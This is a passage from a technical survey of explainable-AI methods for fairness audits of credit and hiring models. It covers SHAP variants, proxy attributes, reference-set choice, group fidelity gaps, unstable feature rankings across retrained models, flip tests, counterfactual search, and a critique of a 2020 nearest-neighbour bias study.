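In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how people's real characteristics affect one another, so an analyst should measure what one input does by setting it and leaving the others alone. They object that the conditional version can give a feature a non-zero attribution even when the model doesn't use it, as it does with group in the example.

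Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the interventional version can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. Its attribution of 0 to group accurately describes the formula but doesn't show that the average score is one point lower in Group B.

The conditional version reflects that difference, but it can't identify neighbourhood as a proxy for group. Any characteristic that varies with neighbourhood would also receive an attribution if an auditor added it as an input the model doesn't use. Dog ownership would receive one, for example, if people with z = 0 were more likely to own dogs. The −0.25 is therefore no evidence that the lender chose neighbourhood to stand in for group.

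*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version of SHAP is right in general and that the choice should depend on the use. On this view, SHAP correctly answers the question its user has chosen. Zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the program used the applicant's group, and −0.25 is a reasonable summary for someone who wants to know how much knowing the group would change a forecast of the score.

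The same work favours the interventional version for most uses. Its evidence includes a test on a loan-default model, which measured how far applicants could reduce their predicted risk by changing the features each version identified. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this preference for separating the model from the people it affects, which makes the model's impact on real populations harder to assess. The criticism is fair if an auditor stops at the attributions, but knowing which inputs a model uses is still valuable. In the example, interventional SHAP correctly identifies neighbourhood as the only input that affects the score, so an investigator knows which input to change when testing for the source of the gap.

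In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that SHAP may inform an investigation into whether a model is inappropriately biased, but doubt that it directly answers any specific question about that bias. They also warn against treating attributions as advice. If a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average score is 0. An applicant with x = 1 scores 2, so SHAP gives x an attribution of +2. The applicant might conclude that a higher x would help, but raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1.

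### When the attribute is missing or barely used

If group membership is not a model input, SHAP and LIME normally give it no attribution. At the neighbourhood lender, every rejected applicant gets the same explanation: an attribution of −1.1 to neighbourhood. About 78% of those rejected belong to Group B, but nobody could learn this by reading the explanations one at a time. An auditor would have to compare the groups, using a fairness metric or a method that divides the gap between them among the features.

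A recent example suggests that including the protected attribute may not help much. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) describe a tool that checks a dataset for bias while a programmer is still writing code. They tried it on US census records, with the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Race was one of the inputs, but its SHAP importance was 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. Yet the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, well below the four-fifths threshold.

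Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari infer that race affects the predictions through correlated proxies. This is plausible, since the neighbourhood example produces the same pattern, but the two figures alone can't establish it. Retraining the network without the suspected proxies would test the inference directly, by showing whether the gap narrows. The tool also analyses a small neural network that it trains on the data itself, so its results may not hold for a model that a company uses. And it divides each protected attribute into two groups at a fixed cut-off, which suits sex but not race, which has five categories in the census data. The ratio of 0.564 may therefore combine groups that an auditor would want to keep apart.

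A low attribution is even weaker evidence if the model's developer wants to hide bias. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, note that someone can build a biased model so that LIME and SHAP miss the bias.

### Correlated and combined inputs

When two inputs carry the same information, SHAP may divide the credit between them in a way that depends on details that don't affect any applicant's score. Suppose the lender's records contain neighbourhood twice, once from the application form and once from a credit report, and the two entries always match. One model uses 2 × the first entry, and another adds the two entries together. Each applicant gets the same score from both models. For the applicant with z = 0, interventional SHAP attributes −1.1 to the first entry and 0 to the second in the first model, but −0.55 to each entry in the second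 model. An auditor looking for features with an attribution larger than 1 in magnitude would flag neighbourhood in the first model and miss it in the second.

The conditional version treats the two models alike, but adding the second entry changes the attribution for group. Group receives −0.5 when it comes first and nothing otherwise. With two inputs, it comes first in half of the orders, so its attribution is −0.25. With three, it comes first in a third of them, so its attribution shrinks to −0.17. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general and point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

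One response is to use causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features are added. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant, asymmetric Shapley values, that can place a cause before its effects. If group membership influences where people live, group always comes first, and the conditional attributions become −0.5 for group and −0.6 for neighbourhood. If the analyst always put neighbourhood first, they would be 0 and −1.1. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation, but the analyst must at least state a causal assumption that others can dispute.

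SHAP also divides credit among features when a model reacts to a combination of them. Suppose a hiring model deducts one point from women with a career gap and nothing from anyone else. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex have a career gap, so the average deduction is 0.25. The table gives the attributions for two applicants with career gaps.

| | Score | Sex | Career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
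| Woman with a gap | −1 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Man with a gap | 0 | +0.375 | −0.125 |

The career gap gets a negative attribution for the man, even though the model never penalises men for gaps, because the expected score falls from −0.25 to −0.5 when the calculation includes the gap before his sex. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional versions give the same attributions. A reader who saw only the two attributions for the career gap might conclude that the model penalises gaps in everyone, and more heavily in women.

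### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

SHAP compares an applicant with a reference set, and using a different set can change the explanation. The table below shows the attribution for neighbourhood when z = 0 and neighbourhood is the only input.

| Reference set | Average score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Group A | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Group B | 0.6 | −0.6 |
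| Approved applicants | 2 | −2 |
| Rejected applicants | 0 | 0 |

All of these figures are correct. The fourth row would suit a rejected applicant who wants to know how they differed from people who got a loan. A comparison with other rejected applicants shows no effect, because they all have z = 0. If an auditor compared each person only with members of their own group, the attributions would average zero in both groups, and the explanations would show none of the gap between the groups.

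*The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore argues that the user should choose the reference set deliberately, as part of the question, instead of leaving it to the software. There is seldom an obvious neutral choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that, for tabular data, filling in absent features with zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attributions. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a new reference dataset changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so a larger sample from the old one will not remove the difference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose that anyone who publishes attributions also publish the choices behind them.

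### Copies that resemble nobody

LIME and interventional SHAP can produce records that no real person could have. Suppose a lender's inputs are income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000 has a ratio of 0.25. The tool may replace only the ratio, producing a copy with the same income and debts but a ratio of 0.8. The training data contained no records like this, so the model's score for the copy is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants, but the score still affects the explanation.

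Conditional SHAP avoids impossible records by filling in only values that fit the known ones. To do this exactly, the analyst would need to know how the remaining features are distributed for every possible set of known features, and 20 features form more than a million such sets. In practice the analyst has to fit a second model of how the features are related, and errors in that model can distort the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions of SHAP a catch-22.

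### Explanations that fit some groups less well

An explanation can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures this by fidelity, how closely an explanation reproduces the original model's decisions. For example, LIME fits a linear model around each person. If these linear models give the same decision as the original model for 90 people out of 100, their fidelity is 90%.

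Unequal fidelity can hide a gap in the original model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that:

gap in the explanation = gap in the model + (average error for Group A − average error for Group B)

Suppose a model approves 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. If its explanations imply approval rates of 50% and 47%, they overstate Group B's rate by 7 points, and the gap appears to be only 3 points. Low fidelity does not always change the apparent gap, because wrongly implied approvals and rejections can cancel out within a group.

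On four datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues tested logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features, and a neural network. They gave neither model the protected attribute. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-explained group fell below LIME's average fidelity.

| Outcome and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
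| Law students passing the bar exam, by race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Average fidelity was above 85% throughout, so an auditor who checked only the average would have missed the 21-point shortfall. The shortfalls were generally smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear explanations suit it better. The worst-explained group was not always the smallest.

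SHAP showed no gaps in fidelity when the explanation included every feature. This is weak evidence for SHAP, because its attributions add up to the model's score by construction, whether or not they divide that score sensibly among the features. When the researchers kept only some of the features, as people often do to make an explanation readable, SHAP showed gaps too.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to narrow the gaps in fidelity between groups. For neural networks, they gave extra weight to the cases that LIME's first attempt got wrong, which narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not close them. For small decision trees that imitate the whole model, training on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. Making the original model fairer reduced many of the gaps. On the law-school data, this reduced the tree's average fidelity gap between racial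 groups from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the model performed somewhat worse.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues later looked for the causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024). They simulated 20,000 people and changed one property of the data at a time. The table gives the largest difference in LIME's fidelity between the two groups, in percentage points. All of these maximums came from neural networks.

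| What the researchers varied | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| How a feature relates to the outcome in each group | 27.6 |
| Which values of a feature the training data cover for the disadvantaged group | 4.5 |
| The disadvantaged group's share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The importance of a feature left out of the model | 1.6 |

In the first case, the gap was smaller when the model could use group membership, because it could then learn a separate relationship for each group. When group membership had no direct effect on the outcome, including it tended to widen the gap. Collecting more records from the disadvantaged group made little difference to models that did not use group membership. Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that unequal explanations can come from the data or the model as well as from LIME. The sizes of these gaps depend on how they built the simulation.

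Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, attribute more of the problem to the explanation methods. They tested six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on GPT-2 and four other older language models. Some of their data paired sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce explanations that differed significantly in quality between the male and female versions, even when the models were trained only on balanced data. In one set of tasks, however, the model had to identify the gender in the sentence, and a difference there does not show how much worse the explanation of a loan or hiring decision would be. The researchers also measured quality differently from the earlier studies, for instance by removing the words that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed, so the sizes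 of the gaps are not comparable.

Some companies may now use a language model to turn SHAP values into a paragraph for the customer, which can introduce more errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this on several datasets, including German credit records. GPT-4o mini tended to name the state of the applicant's checking account as the most important feature, whatever the SHAP values were. That answer was correct for 57% of men but only 38% of women, so the model identified the top feature correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. The smaller models produced 19 such disparities between groups. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, produced none, mainly because they correctly handled the cases that misled the others. But accurate wording cannot fix the SHAP values. Even from a perfect summary, every applicant rejected by the neighbourhood lender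 would learn only that their neighbourhood had lowered their score.

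## Why feature rankings change between models and between tools

A lender that trains its model twice on similar records can get two equally accurate models with different explanations for the same rejection. This happens when two features carry much of the same information, as income and the debt-to-income ratio do, because a model can get that information from either one.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

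Suppose a lender measures both features in standard deviations from the average, so an income of 1 is one standard deviation above average. People with high incomes tend to have low debt ratios, and the correlation between the two is −0.9. The best possible score is income minus ratio. Because the lender has limited data, each training run misses it slightly:

Model 1: score = 1.2 × income − 0.8 × ratio

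Model 2: score = 0.8 × income − 1.2 × ratio

The two models are equally accurate. Each has an average squared distance of 0.008 from the best score, which is tiny compared with the variance of the scores, about 3.8. An applicant with an income of −1 and a ratio of 1 gets a score of −2 from both. SHAP attributes −1.2 to income and −0.8 to the ratio in Model 1, but −0.8 to income and −1.2 to the ratio in Model 2. The main reason for the rejection is low income in Model 1 and high debt in Model 2.

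The choice between such models can also affect the gap between groups. If Group B's average income is 0.2 lower than Group A's and its average debt ratio is 0.6 higher, the gap in average scores is 0.72 in Model 1 and 0.88 in Model 2. A lender using Model 2 could narrow the gap by switching to Model 1 without losing accuracy, so part of the gap comes from the choice of model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how training produces these differences. Gradient boosting, a common method for credit models, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use income, it captures much of the information that income and the debt ratio share, so later trees gain less from using the ratio. Random forests are less prone to this because they build each tree independently.

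Feature rankings can differ between models because of random choices in the training software or because of the data. When Caraker and colleagues varied only the software's random choices across 50 models, 67 pairs of features often changed order. When they fixed those choices and gave each model a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs did.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues rank features by their average SHAP value across people, ignoring plus and minus signs. They set three requirements for a ranking:

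- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose income has the larger attribution in Model 1 and the debt ratio has the larger one in Model 2. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must then keep that order for Model 2, where it is unfaithful. Ranking the debt ratio higher would be unfaithful to Model 1.

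Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Their full Lean project contains 305 theorems, and while writing it they found two contradictions in their original assumptions. The proof establishes what follows if retraining reverses the order of two features, but how often that happens has to be measured on real data.

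In a survey of 77 public datasets, researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than two of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more (a flip rate above 10%). They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

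A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of features exceeds the flip-rate limit, so the survey does not show that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models can easily miss a pair whose true flip rate is near 10%. But the survey can also wrongly classify datasets as unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the limit, and a dataset with ten such pairs would have about a 54% chance of being misclassified if the pairs were independent.

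The ranking of two correlated features becomes unstable only if they are also about equally important. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never became unstable. In Caraker and colleagues' artificial credit data, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but a flip rate of only 8%, although they suggest that the order of these two features can be close to random in credit models.

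### Is an audit for proxies a coin flip?

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits for proxy discrimination. Suppose an auditor flags a lender's model if neighbourhood, a proxy for race, ranks above income. If the two features are correlated and equally important on average, the auditor will flag the models from half of all training runs. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree half the time. Caraker and colleagues conclude that such audits are "provably unreliable" when features are strongly correlated.

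The feature ranking in this result varies by chance between retrained models. If a lender rejects people with one fixed model, exact SHAP values for that model will be the same for every auditor who uses the same settings. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes the set of possible models, not a single deployed one. A lender whose deployed model depends heavily on neighbourhood therefore can't defend it by arguing that another training run might have produced a different model. The result does matter if the lender retrains every month, or if an auditor has to rebuild the model because the lender won't share it.

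The figure of one half also requires the two features to have equal average importance. At the usual 5% significance level, the corollary as Caraker and colleagues state it allows the averages to differ by more than one standard deviation of the variation between models. In their own tests, pairs that were 1 to 1.28 standard deviations apart had a flip rate of 15%.

Their experiments don't establish how much two features' effects must differ for their ranking to be stable, so an auditor can't take a safe threshold from them. They varied the difference between the features' true effects on the outcome in artificial data with a correlation of 0.9. At a difference of 0.2, such as effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one set of experiments gave a flip rate of 48% and another gave 0%.

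The corollary applies only to audits that compare ranks. If the debt ratio in the example were the suspected proxy, its rank would differ between the models, second in Model 1 and first in Model 2. But its attribution for the rejected applicant is substantial in both, at −0.8 and −1.2, so an auditor who asked only whether each model uses the ratio would find that both do.

### Averaging over many models

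Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different random choices, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. For each pair of features, the analyst calculates:

Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √25)

Suppose income is on average 0.02 more important than the debt ratio, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the models. Then Z is 0.02/0.02 = 1, below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the analyst reports a tie. If the average difference were 0.06, Z would be 3, and the analyst would rank income first.

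Averaging over 25 models does not always stop two features from swapping ranks. In a German credit dataset, averaging reduced the flip rate for one pair of features from 40% to zero. But in a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 still had a flip rate of 30% after averaging over 25 models.

The average shows which features models trained this way on these data tend to use. This can help an investigator tell whether the data and procedure reliably produce a model that depends on neighbourhood, or whether one training run happened to do so.

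Averaging feature importance across Models 1 and 2 gives income and the debt ratio equal importance, but the average does not describe the model that made a particular decision. If the lender uses Model 1, an applicant gains 1.2 points by raising their income by one standard deviation and 0.8 points by lowering their debt ratio by one standard deviation.

This matters because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that the top reason for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging across models gave every applicant a stable top reason or a tie. They recommend these averages for rejection notices, but a stable reason can be wrong for the model that rejected the applicant. For investigating a deployed model, they suggest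 reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability, which would also be a better approach for rejection notices.

### Different tools for the same model

Rankings can also differ between explanation tools applied to the same model. Caraker and colleagues cite work by Krishna and others that documented this "disagreement problem" in 2022.

Some disagreement arises because the tools measure different things. Suppose the score from the earlier LIME example, which stops rising once income reaches $30,000, also falls by 0.05 for each missed payment. An applicant earns $40,000 and has missed two payments. Half of the reference applicants earn $20,000 and so get 0.2 points less for income, and the other half earn $40,000. The reference applicants have missed one payment on average.

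| | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (contribution compared with the average) | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| LIME with a narrow width (effect of a small change) | 0 | −0.05 per payment |

SHAP ranks income first because the applicant earns more than average, while LIME ranks missed payments first because a small change in income would not affect the score. Both rankings are correct, but someone who sees only "most important feature" in a report cannot tell that the two tools measure different things.

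*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that developers can exploit disagreement between explanations to build models whose explanations always look harmless. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the tool and its settings before seeing any results.

Changing tools does not solve the retraining problem. In the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after an analyst shuffles one feature's values. Across retrained models, 41% of feature pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. Almost all the pairs unstable with SHAP were also unstable with permutation importance.

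### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a different limit, which applies to a single fixed model. They ask whether a user can tell from a feature's attribution how the score would respond if that feature changed a little. The theorem has four premises:

- The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a ranking.
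- If the model simply adds together separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. They call this linearity.
- The feature is continuous, and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes that interests the user.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones made of straight segments. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

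SHAP meets the first two conditions. It has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they summarise the theorem as showing that these properties can't coexist.

The following invented models, whose only feature is income, show why the theorem holds. An applicant earns $30,000. Half of the reference applicants earn $20,000 and half earn $50,000.

| Income | Score in Model 3 | Score in Model 4 |
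|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reference) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| $25,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| $30,000 (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $35,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| $50,000 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The average reference score is 0.40 in both models, so SHAP gives income an attribution of +0.10 in both. Yet a raise of $5,000 would increase the applicant's score in Model 3 and reduce it in Model 4. The attribution depends on the scores of people far from the applicant, and these can vary without affecting what happens nearby. In general, for any rule that a user might apply to the attributions:

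specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a user wants to detect models in which a raise would lower the score, sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting one, across all such models. Specificity is its lowest chance of clearing a model in which a raise would help. A coin flip has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and no rule can beat random guessing by this standard.

This worst-case result means that any rule will fail on some models. It doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong half the time on the models lenders use, and it doesn't directly cover features with only two values, such as sex in many datasets.

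Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only small changes to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

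Some researchers recommend testing the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the scores. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of models that are sensitive to those features, with no false alarms.

In later work, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other people, beyond what the decision itself reveals. They prove that SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, but is informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by limiting its model's complexity and telling people the limit.

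*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and it recommends attributions to groups of features instead. In the first example, income and the debt ratio have a combined attribution of −2 in both Model 1 and Model 2, so treating them as one group removes the disagreement. But if one feature in the group is a suspected proxy and the other is a legitimate measure of risk, an auditor needs to know how much is attributed to each, which the combined figure doesn't show.

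### Explanations after a fairness correction

Correcting a model for fairness may also change how its features rank in explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained four types of model on three datasets, then retrained them with a limit on the equalised odds gap between Black people and everyone else. They ranked the features by average SHAP value before and after. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order did not change and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

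| Model | Urinary infections in children (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding in heart patients (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings changed least for logistic regression and most for neural networks. The changes sometimes differed by race. In the random forest that predicted reoffending, the correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for others.

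The lowest figure, 0.61, comes from a correction that cut the share of urinary infections the neural network detected from 53% to about 1%. The correction narrowed the gap in error rates, but a hospital would not use such a model, so the change in its explanations has little practical meaning.

Anderson and Visweswaran describe many of the rankings as significantly different after the correction, but their test doesn't show this. They tested whether the correlation between the rankings before and after was significantly different from zero, and when it wasn't, they counted the ranking as changed. By this standard, the random forest's ranking for urinary infections changed significantly even though the correlation was 0.93, which with seven features is possible only if two pairs of neighbours swapped places.

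They also report no comparison with ordinary retraining, which can reorder correlated features without any fairness correction. To isolate the effect of the correction, they would need to train each uncorrected model several times and check whether its rankings differ more from the corrected model's rankings than from each other.

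## Testing a model with altered copies and similar people

An auditor who distrusts feature rankings can test a model directly. The auditor can change a person's record and see whether the decision changes, or compare the person with similar people in the other group.

### The flip test

A flip test has four steps:

1. Run the model on one person's record.
2. Copy the record and change only the protected attribute, for example from female to male.
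3. Run the model on the copy.
4. Compare the two decisions.

If changing only the attribute in a copy of a person's record changes the decision, the model uses the attribute directly, and the attribute decides the outcome for anyone with the same other features. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works. But the result holds only for that combination of features, and the same change might make no difference to a richer applicant.

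Repeating the test for everyone gives a flip rate, the share of decisions that change. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, fitted a logistic regression to US census records as a stand-in for a hiring model, with an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. Setting sex, race and age group to the values of the advantaged groups for 14,653 people changed 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9% of the people went from rejected to accepted, while 7.1% went from accepted to rejected.

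Barach then reversed all the flipped decisions, which raised the disparate impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449. The published figures imply that the share of men who passed fell from about 18% to 8%, while the share of women rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%, so most of the change in pass rates was a loss for men. Men already have the advantaged value for sex, so their losses must come from either the change of age group or a baseline other than the stated one. The paper doesn't explain which.

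Flip rates need more care when a model's output varies between runs, as a language model's often does. Suppose a model approves a record 70% of the time and its altered copy 60% of the time. If an auditor runs each once, the decisions will differ 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). But two runs of the original would differ 42% of the time and two runs of the copy 48%, an average of 45% from noise alone. The real effect of 10 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only one point (0.1² = 0.01). *Instability Floors* (2026) recommends reporting flip rates beside this noise level and testing whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

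### What the flip test misses

A flip test leaves proxies unchanged. The lender that scored applicants only by neighbourhood would pass every flip test, because changing an applicant's group would never change its decision. In Barach's second dataset, the COMPAS records, changing race altered 2.7% of decisions, and reversing those decisions raised the disparate impact ratio only from 0.645 to 0.703. Most of the gap came through other inputs, such as age and earlier offences.

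The altered copy may also describe a person who could not exist. The census data have a field for family relationship, so changing a married man's sex can produce a female "husband". Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that such impossible records can make the test's result arbitrary. Suppose only men have a certain combination of features, and a model passes the flip test. Reversing the model's decision for a woman with that combination makes it fail, although its decisions for real people stay the same. A developer could also make a failing model pass by changing its output only for impossible records.

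### Searching for a contrasting case

A flip test starts from the protected attribute. A search for a contrasting case starts from the decision and looks for the smallest change that would reverse it:

x′ = the record closest to x for which f(x′) is favourable

The auditor first chooses a measure of distance between records, then rules out changes that make no sense, such as lowering a person's age. A program then searches the remaining records for the one closest to the original that gets the other decision.

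*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes PreCoF, a method that looks for bias using contrasting cases. If the closest contrasting case differs only in the protected attribute, the bias is explicit. PreCoF also compares how often each feature changes in the cases for each group. For example, if rejected women usually need a different occupation and rejected men usually need more savings, occupation may be a proxy worth investigating.

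*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that lets the user write such restrictions as equations and inequalities. The tool searches a decision tree, which is either the model itself or a simpler imitation of it. For one 61-year-old man in the census data, the closest contrasting case had capital gains just above $5,095. When the researchers trained a second tree on other records, the figure rose to $5,119, so advice based on the first tree could fail under the second.

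On the census data, REASONX found much closer cases than DiCE, an established tool. With race and sex held fixed, the average distance was 0.07 or less, compared with 0.53 or more for DiCE. But REASONX found a case for only 96% of people, while DiCE always found one.

State and colleagues also used REASONX to look for bias by age, race and sex. Reversing a decision tree's predictions depended more on these attributes than reversing those of a tree imitating XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model. This is weak evidence that XGBoost itself is less biased. In their other tests on the same data, a three-level imitation disagreed with XGBoost for about 8% of people, and a tree that small can easily leave out an attribute that matters only in close decisions.

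### The 2020 nearest-neighbour study

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed using real people instead of altered copies. They argued that LIME and SHAP are untrustworthy because these tools generate unrealistic records, and that the many fairness metrics give contradictory results.

They used the Adult dataset, which contains US census records for 48,842 people, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, they searched the training data for the 5, 10 or 20 nearest people whose recorded income was above $50,000. If these neighbours differed from the person only in sex or race, they counted the person as unfairly treated. Over ten random splits of the data, this applied to 10–17% of test points on average.

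The paper's one detailed example is a Black woman who received an unfavourable prediction. Neither she nor any of her five neighbours had capital gains or losses.

| | Age | Marital status | Occupation | Race and sex | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 59 | Married | Sales | White man | 40 |
| Neighbour 2 | 31 | Married | Sales | White man | 40 |
| Neighbour 3 | 45 | Married | Professional | White man | 40 |
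| Neighbour 4 | 63 | Separated | Professional | White woman | 40 |
| Neighbour 5 | 17 | Never married | Professional | White man | 40 |
| Person tested | 42 | Divorced | Clerical | Black woman | 38 |

When the researchers changed her record to that of a white man, the prediction became favourable. LIME had ranked capital gains first and sex eighth, and had not listed race. SHAP had identified marital status as the feature pushing her towards the unfavourable outcome, and had listed sex but not race. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that their method was more valid than either tool in this case.

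The neighbours don't support that conclusion. None of them shares her marital status or occupation, and their ages run from 17 to 63, so they differ from her in much more than race and sex. One is a woman, so sex can't explain why that neighbour's outcome was better. The example doesn't meet the paper's rule for raising an alarm, so the 10–17% is hard to interpret.

The search also covers only people with favourable labels. Suppose 100 white men closely resemble the woman and 20 of them earn more than $50,000. The search would return five of the 20 and leave out the other 80, even if the same share of similar Black women earned above that amount.

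Another problem is that the method compares the neighbours' recorded incomes with the model's prediction for the woman. The model may well have given the 17-year-old an unfavourable prediction too, in which case it treated the two alike. The researchers could have checked this by running the model on the neighbours.

The flip test is the convincing evidence because it shows that the model used race, sex or both in this woman's case. The researchers report changing both together, so the test doesn't show whether changing only one would have been enough. They describe their result as similar to an earlier finding by Galhotra and others that flips changed 11% of predictions on the same dataset. But the earlier figure counts flips and the researchers' figure counts people with certain neighbours, so the similarity doesn't confirm their result.

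The paper also defines demographic parity as equal true and false positive rates, which is the definition of equalised odds. It then lists equalised odds as a separate metric, defined using true negative rates. Since a true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, two of the paper's four metrics are the same.

### A low rank and a decisive effect

The flip test doesn't show that LIME and SHAP were wrong about the woman either. A logistic regression adds up contributions in log-odds and predicts a favourable outcome if the total is above zero. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a favourable outcome to the probability of an unfavourable one. Suppose her total is −0.3, changing her sex adds 0.15 and changing her race adds 0.25.

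| Record | Log-odds | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | −0.30 | 0.43 | Unfavourable |
| Sex changed | −0.15 | 0.46 | Unfavourable |
| Race changed | −0.05 | 0.49 | Unfavourable |
| Both changed | +0.10 | 0.52 | Favourable |

If her marital status contributes −1.8, it ranks at the top by size. Several other features could also outrank sex and race, and a chart of the top few would omit both. Yet sex and race together reverse the decision because she is close to the threshold. SHAP makes them look even smaller because it compares her with the average person. For example, if a third of the people in the data are women, SHAP attributes −0.10 to her sex instead of −0.15.

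Barach's audit found the same pattern across the census data. For each decision, Barach calculated the protected attributes' share of the total attribution. Decisions that the flip test changed had a higher share than decisions it didn't change in only 26.5% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. A person far below the threshold can have a large share even when flipping the attribute wouldn't change the decision. The size of the change in score was higher for the changed decisions in 96.3% of comparisons, partly because the same change determines whether a decision flips.

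### Who counts as similar

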